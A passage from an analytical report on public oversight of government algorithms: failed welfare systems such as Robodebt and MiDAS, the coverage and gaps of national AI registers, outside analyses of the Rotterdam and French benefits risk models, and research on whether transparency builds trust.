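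| **Dutch childcare benefits** (learned model and officials' strict rules) | Parents and their lawyer; a legal adviser in 2017 | The tax authority, its ministers or a court | Press, parliament and a change in the court's rulings | More than two and a half years from the memo | More than 40,000 parents |
| **MiDAS** (fixed rules) | Claimants and their lawyers | The agency or a court | The agency, after a lawsuit | 22 months from launch | About 44,000 false accusations |
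| **South African grant** (fixed rules) | Researchers and a Treasury team, 2021 | The minister, the agency or a court | Nothing yet; the appeal is pending | Over five years so far | Perhaps 4.5 million wrong refusals, by the 2021 estimate |
| **Smart Check** (learned model) | The city's own testers | The city | The city | About eight months from the start of the pilot | About 1,600 applicants in the pilot |

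Supporters of self-supervision say that officials learn of faults first, and most of these cases support this. In Australia, the Netherlands and South Africa, people in government had described serious faults years before anyone stopped them. But these people could not stop the systems themselves, and superiors can ignore a lawyer's memo, for example. The people with the power to act wanted the savings or did not want to admit a mistake, which supports the argument that an operator's own interests get in the way of correcting errors.

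The outside bodies also performed poorly. Ombudsmen investigated in both countries in 2017, but the Australian ombudsman accepted a false account and the Dutch one could only make a recommendation. The Dutch data protection authority could impose fines but acted late. Courts could end the harm, but only if somebody brought a case, and the Dutch court wrongly sided with the government for years.

None of the five systems had an outside inspector who examined it regularly, ran independent tests and could order the agency to stop using it. The cases therefore show that weak or late outside supervision often fails, but not whether stronger supervision would work. They also suggest what an inspector would need, such as his own lawyer and the original instructions for the 2014 advice in the Australian case, and the power to make the tax authority pay in the Dutch case.

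### Old programs and unreported successes

Robodebt, MiDAS and the South African checks were not AI in the modern sense, and Robodebt's central calculation was a division by 26. Their failures still matter for AI because they had more to do with who could act on a warning than with how the program worked. Anyone with a calculator could find Robodebt's error, but ending the scheme took five years. If Human Services had used a learned model, its lawyers might not have noticed a problem.

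Learned models could also prove easier to correct in one respect, because developers routinely test them on past cases and count the errors, as Amsterdam did. But an agency may see no need to test a rule that looks like simple arithmetic. Michigan calculated MiDAS's error rate only after people had sued.

The biggest weakness of this evidence is that it consists mostly of scandals. Suppose agencies find 1,000 serious faults in a year and quietly correct 950 of them. Journalists and inquiries will write about some of the other 50, all of which the agencies failed to correct. Someone who read only their reports would think that self-supervision never works, although it worked 95% of the time. Good outside supervision is also hard to see, because when an inspector blocks a bad program before launch, there are no victims to interview. The errors in Spain's BOSCO program came to light only because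 Civio investigated them.

Nobody has compared similar systems under different supervisors. The closest pair among these five is the Dutch tax authority's model and Amsterdam's, since both chose people for checks in the same country. But Amsterdam ran only a tiny pilot, after the national scandal. Both operators also supervised themselves, so having a separate supervisor cannot explain why only one of them stopped.

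## Is published information complete, used and acted on?

The reporters who exposed the Dutch childcare benefits affair had to press the government for documents for years. Supporters of transparency hope outsiders would find such faults sooner if authorities published information without being asked. For that to happen, an authority has to publish enough, and somebody has to read it, notice the fault and report it. Then someone with power over the system has to correct the fault.

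Suppose a country's agencies run 1,000 faulty programs and describe 500 of them in a public register. Outsiders have time to study 50. They can see the fault in 20 and complain about 15, and the agencies correct five. If a new law made the agencies register all 1,000 programs, outsiders would still have time to study only 50, and the agencies would probably still correct about five. A longer register helps only if more people read it or if it leads them to the worst systems.

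### What an entry contains

Many governments now keep public registers describing the AI systems or algorithms that authorities use. Britain had published 125 records by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on an OECD website. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions in June. US agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase at 105%, but it starts from a lower total for 2024.

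These totals are a poor guide to how open a government is, or even to how much AI it uses. NASA reported 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. It told FedScoop that its use of AI had not changed much and that it had started counting research projects in its reports.

| Register | Entries | What an entry should contain | How much of the logic it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | 125 (April 2026) | A plain-language summary and a more technical section | A description of how the tool works |
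| **Netherlands** | 1,450 (June 2026) | Purpose, data, method, safeguards, status and any impact assessments | A description, which may name the method |
| **Canada** | 409 (November 2025) | Purpose, users, status, capabilities, data sources, developer and results | The type of technology |
| **United States** | About 3,600 (for 2025) | Problem, benefits, outputs, supplier and data, plus safeguards for high-impact uses in operation | Any demographic factors, and a link to the code if it is already open source |
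| **European Union** | Planned | Provider, purpose, status, data and logic | A "basic and concise" description, but not for police or migration systems |

Nobody could find Anna's severance-pay error in an entry that met these requirements. Her agency could truthfully write that a program compares claimants' income with the legal limit and that a caseworker confirms the result. The registers mostly give a system's purpose and a loose description, without rules, weights or thresholds. According to one summary in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the health inspectorate uses a decision tree to help prioritise new care providers, but the summary does not list the tree's branches.

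The American inventory can lead readers to the code behind some AI uses. *AI in Action*, an official summary of the 2024 inventory, reports that over 40% of uses included custom-developed code, much of it public. But OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) asks agencies for a link only where the code is already open.

### The systems that nobody listed

Readers can't tell from a register what it leaves out. Most of the known gaps were found because auditors could question officials, or because researchers had heard of a system from another source.

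The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the federal tax agency's AI inventory omitted several tools that officials said were contracted to help build criminal cases. The Small Business Administration (SBA) published no inventory for 2021 to 2024, although the law required one. It released its first in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventory.

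In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (October 2024), 70 government organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. Only 5% of these, about 22, were in the public register. Many of the systems were experiments or internal tools, so this figure overstates how much the public was missing about decisions on people. For 35% of the systems in use, the organisations did not know whether the system was working as intended, so they could not have told the public.

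The Dutch register has grown since then, but authorities do not have to use it. In *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve* (2025), the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, calls for a legal duty to register. At that time, more than half of municipalities and over three-quarters of independent administrative bodies had registered nothing. Readers can see such gaps on the register's dashboard, which names every municipality, province and regional service that has published no entries. In June 2026, only two of the 25 regional health services had published any. The Dutch government has asked its audit service to check whether the entries are complete and accurate.

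British departments published records faster once they had a deadline. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised the government in March 2025 because only 33 records had appeared by that January. The government promised to publish a record of every relevant tool it had identified in its departments, and did so by the end of the year. The promise did not cover the many public bodies attached to those departments or guarantee that records would stay current, and the record for GOV.UK Chat is now out of date.

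Canada's register covers 42 institutions, although the federal government has more than 200. The Government of Canada says it assembled this first version from existing sources, such as impact assessments and answers to parliamentary questions. *Bureaucratic Silences* points out that the register has no entry named Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use to process visa applications and that lawyers and researchers have criticised for years. The immigration department maintains that Chinook does not use AI. If so, the omission follows from the register's definition, but a refused applicant would have the same reasons to want to know about the tool as if it did use AI.

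### Blank fields and convenient labels

Some register entries omit the information critics would most want. The Dutch data protection authority found that only 5% of registered algorithms had a fundamental rights assessment. In Canada, nearly a quarter of entries do not specify the system's data. The Canadian border agency's system for flagging high-risk travellers and goods draws on 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system on the register, but its entry explains almost nothing about how officers check the flags.

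In the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, the Treasury Board Secretariat had promised to publish more, including how models were trained, how departments looked for bias and who was accountable. The government reported in June 2026 that it was drafting a second version of the register, due by the end of the year.

US agencies must answer extra questions about high-impact systems that are fully in use, such as whether they tested the system before launch, whether somebody independent reviewed it and whether people can appeal. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the entries for these systems lacked some of the required information. When the answer about testing is missing, a reader cannot tell whether the agency skipped the test or ran it and did not report it.

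An agency can avoid these questions by deciding that a system is not high-impact. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that had lost their higher-risk label, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In over half of the 32 cases, the agency said the system was not the "principal basis" for a decision. FedScoop counted another group of 110 uses that the rules presume to be high-impact but agencies had classified otherwise. Some of these judgements may be right. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether a system is the principal basis for a decision and easier to tell whether it plays any part.

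Ewout Irrgang, vice-president of the Dutch Court of Audit, also warned that government bodies assess their own risks and have an incentive to call a system minimal-risk, because it then has to meet fewer requirements. Of the 1,450 Dutch descriptions, only 41 are labelled high-risk AI, and more than half are in the category "other algorithms". The high-risk count may be too low, since the data protection authority found that organisations often mislabel AI systems as algorithms, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026).

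These findings also show that some people read the registers. Brookings could trace the lost labels only because agencies had published two years of entries, and Friedler noticed that the Department of Veterans Affairs had described its safeguards in more detail the year before. Several agencies edited their inventories around a compliance deadline in April 2026, with some adding detail and others removing the high-impact label.

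Since February 2025, Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI. A year later, ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many agencies had not made theirs easy to find or informative.

### A closed section for police and migration

The EU's database of high-risk AI systems is supposed to bring such information together for 27 countries, but the EU has postponed the requirement to register systems in it. Providers will register their systems, and public authorities will register their use of them. Most entries will be public and will include a short description of the system's data and operating logic. Authorities will also have to add a summary of their assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights.

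Police, migration and border systems go into a section that only the European Commission and national supervisors can read. Under the act as adopted in 2024, providers do not have to describe the logic of these systems even in that section, and the authorities that use them do not have to add the summary. Supervisors can demand the documents separately, but they would have little information for deciding which of many systems to ask about.

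The database will also exclude simple programs such as Anna's. The Dutch data protection authority cites this as a reason to keep national registers, because relatively simple algorithms that award or reclaim benefits can harm people even though they are not AI.

Most countries do not require the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed laws and policies in 135 countries up to September 2025. Of these, 58% had some framework on AI transparency, but only 18%, or about 24 countries, required this disclosure. None of the index's other policy measures scored lower.

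Even the 18% is generous, because a country can require disclosure and still have a patchy register. Adams and colleagues single out Canada, the Netherlands and Colombia for praise. In Colombia, a directive of September 2025 requires public bodies to publish each system's purpose, data and developer. It also covers access to source code or a meaningful explanation, so it comes closer than most registers to disclosing a system's logic. The directive is too recent to tell how well public bodies will comply.

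### Rotterdam's model in reporters' hands

Outsiders have learned far more from complete models than from register entries. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients and choose whom to investigate. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports requested the model under freedom-of-information law. Rotterdam released the code and, after long negotiations, the trained model, and Lighthouse Reports published an analysis with the magazine *Wired* in March 2023. In the files the city sent, the reporters also found data on more than 12,000 people, without their names. Rotterdam had not meant to disclose these data, which shows a risk of releasing such files in a hurry.

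The reporters could run the model themselves, so they could change one fact about an invented person and see how the score changed. Women scored higher than otherwise identical men, and parents higher than people without children. Being young or speaking poor Dutch also raised the score. The model used 315 pieces of information, some of them caseworkers' impressions of a person. The reporters found that for some comment fields, the model registered only whether a caseworker had written a comment. Praise for a claimant's appearance could therefore affect the score in the same way as criticism.

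A plain-language description would probably have mentioned "caseworker assessments" and left readers to assume that the model distinguished good ones from bad. The fault was in how the program turned comments into numbers, a kind of detail that only code or tests reveal.

Rotterdam had already stopped using the model in 2021, so the analysis did not cause it to stop. That year the city's audit office had examined the city's algorithms and warned that this one could produce biased results. The auditors had a right of access and gave this warning about two years before the public could see the evidence. The reporters added a much more detailed account of what was wrong, which other cities with similar models could use. No other authority that Lighthouse approached had given it as much material.

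### Old code from the French benefits fund

In France, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net also had to work with retired models. CNAF, the family benefits fund, at first released code for its risk score with most of the factors blacked out. After the national commission on access to documents supported the group's request, CNAF provided two old versions used between 2010 and 2018. It withheld the version then in use, arguing that fraudsters could exploit it.

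The group calculated scores for typical households and published the results in November 2023. Low income, unemployment, living in a poor neighbourhood, and working while receiving the allowance for disabled adults all raised a household's score. CNAF defended the score by saying it was used to find overpayments, which are more common where people's circumstances and benefits change often. Both accounts can be true, since a model can predict overpayments correctly and still result in mostly the poorest households being inspected.

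The analysis gave the group and its allies material for their lawsuit against the score. CNAF's new model, introduced in January 2026, leaves out claimants' addresses but keeps factors linked to low income. It is hard to tell how far the campaigners influenced it, because the old model was based on data that were years out of date and might have been replaced anyway. But after refusing in 2023 to publish the code of a model in current use, CNAF did publish such code just over two years later, while the lawsuit was pending.

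In both Rotterdam and France, outsiders could study a model only after the authority had stopped using it, so somebody else would have had to check it while it was in use.

### Trust and accuracy

Governments often present registers as a way to win trust. When Canada launched its register, Shafqat Ali, the minister in charge, called it "an important step in building public trust" (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025).

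In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, a Dutch scholar of public management, tested how transparency affects trust. He asked Dutch citizens to imagine a decision involving an algorithm. In one experiment it was a visa refusal, where officials have little discretion, and in the other a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have a lot. He varied whether outsiders had access to the algorithm and whether the person affected received an explanation of the decision.

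Explanations increased trust more than access did. They made people trust the algorithm more, and the official somewhat more. But the effects differed between the two scenarios, so an explanation may not reassure people about every kind of decision. Professionals may also react differently, since explanations did not change the trust of the Dutch police officers whom Grimmelikhuijsen and two colleagues studied in the same year.

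The experiments measured how people felt about a decision, not whether it was right, so an agency that only wants to be trusted would be wrong to conclude from them that it should write better letters and keep its code closed. If Anna's agency sends her a clear letter explaining that her severance pay put her above the income limit, she may trust the decision more and decide not to appeal, which would make the error harder to find.

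Suppose one agency wrongly refuses 2 in 100 claimants and another wrongly refuses 20 in 100. If both start sending friendly explanations, trust in both may rise by the same amount, although people have good reason to distrust the second. Publishing their error rates should raise trust in the first agency and lower it in the second. A more useful experiment would therefore give people both right and wrong decisions and measure whether transparency helps them contest the wrong ones.

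### Unpaid quality controllers

Riikka Koulu, a legal scholar, and Terhi Esko, a sociologist, doubt that the public should have to look for faults in government systems. They read all the statements that authorities and others submitted while Finland was drafting its general law on automated decisions. In the University of Helsinki's *Empowering Citizens*, they report that citizens' views were "conspicuously absent". The statements mostly described what authorities needed, and implied that citizens were not expected to understand the technology.

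Yet the same citizens have to notice when the technology fails. Koulu and Esko warn that people may become responsible for the quality of the whole system as well as for their own rights. They give the example of a website's form for reporting accessibility problems, which is useful, but the owner may come to rely on it and leave unreported problems unfixed. With automated decisions, people have to know enough to suspect an error, and many assume that a computer is right. Koulu adds that people need to understand how the authorities work as well as how to use computers.

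Defenders of openness can reply that citizens do not have to read the published information themselves, because others can read it for them. Journalists examined Rotterdam's model, a digital rights group examined the French one, and Civio found two errors in Spain's BOSCO program from documents that few applicants would have understood.

This is a good answer for a few prominent systems. The Dutch register alone contains 694 descriptions of high-risk or "impactful" systems. If journalists and associations could examine ten a year as closely as they examined Rotterdam's model, they would need almost 70 years, and the systems would keep changing. AI tools can help them read code faster, but can't shorten the years of requests and lawsuits that came first in Spain and France. These groups also choose their own subjects and depend on donations or readers, so they may never examine an obscure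 permit system in a small town.

Readers who act on the public's behalf often rely on citizens to show them where to look. Civio asked for BOSCO's documents after hearing from people the program had turned down. These readers take over the difficult part of the work, but someone who has lost a benefit may still have to notice a problem first.

A reader who finds a fault in a system still needs the authority to respond. Under OMB's guidance, US agencies are to publish an email address for questions about their inventories, but they do not have to answer the questions or correct a system. Finnish authorities must act on errors they learn of, but the deployment decisions they publish need not include the system's rules, so readers may be unable to find errors in those rules.
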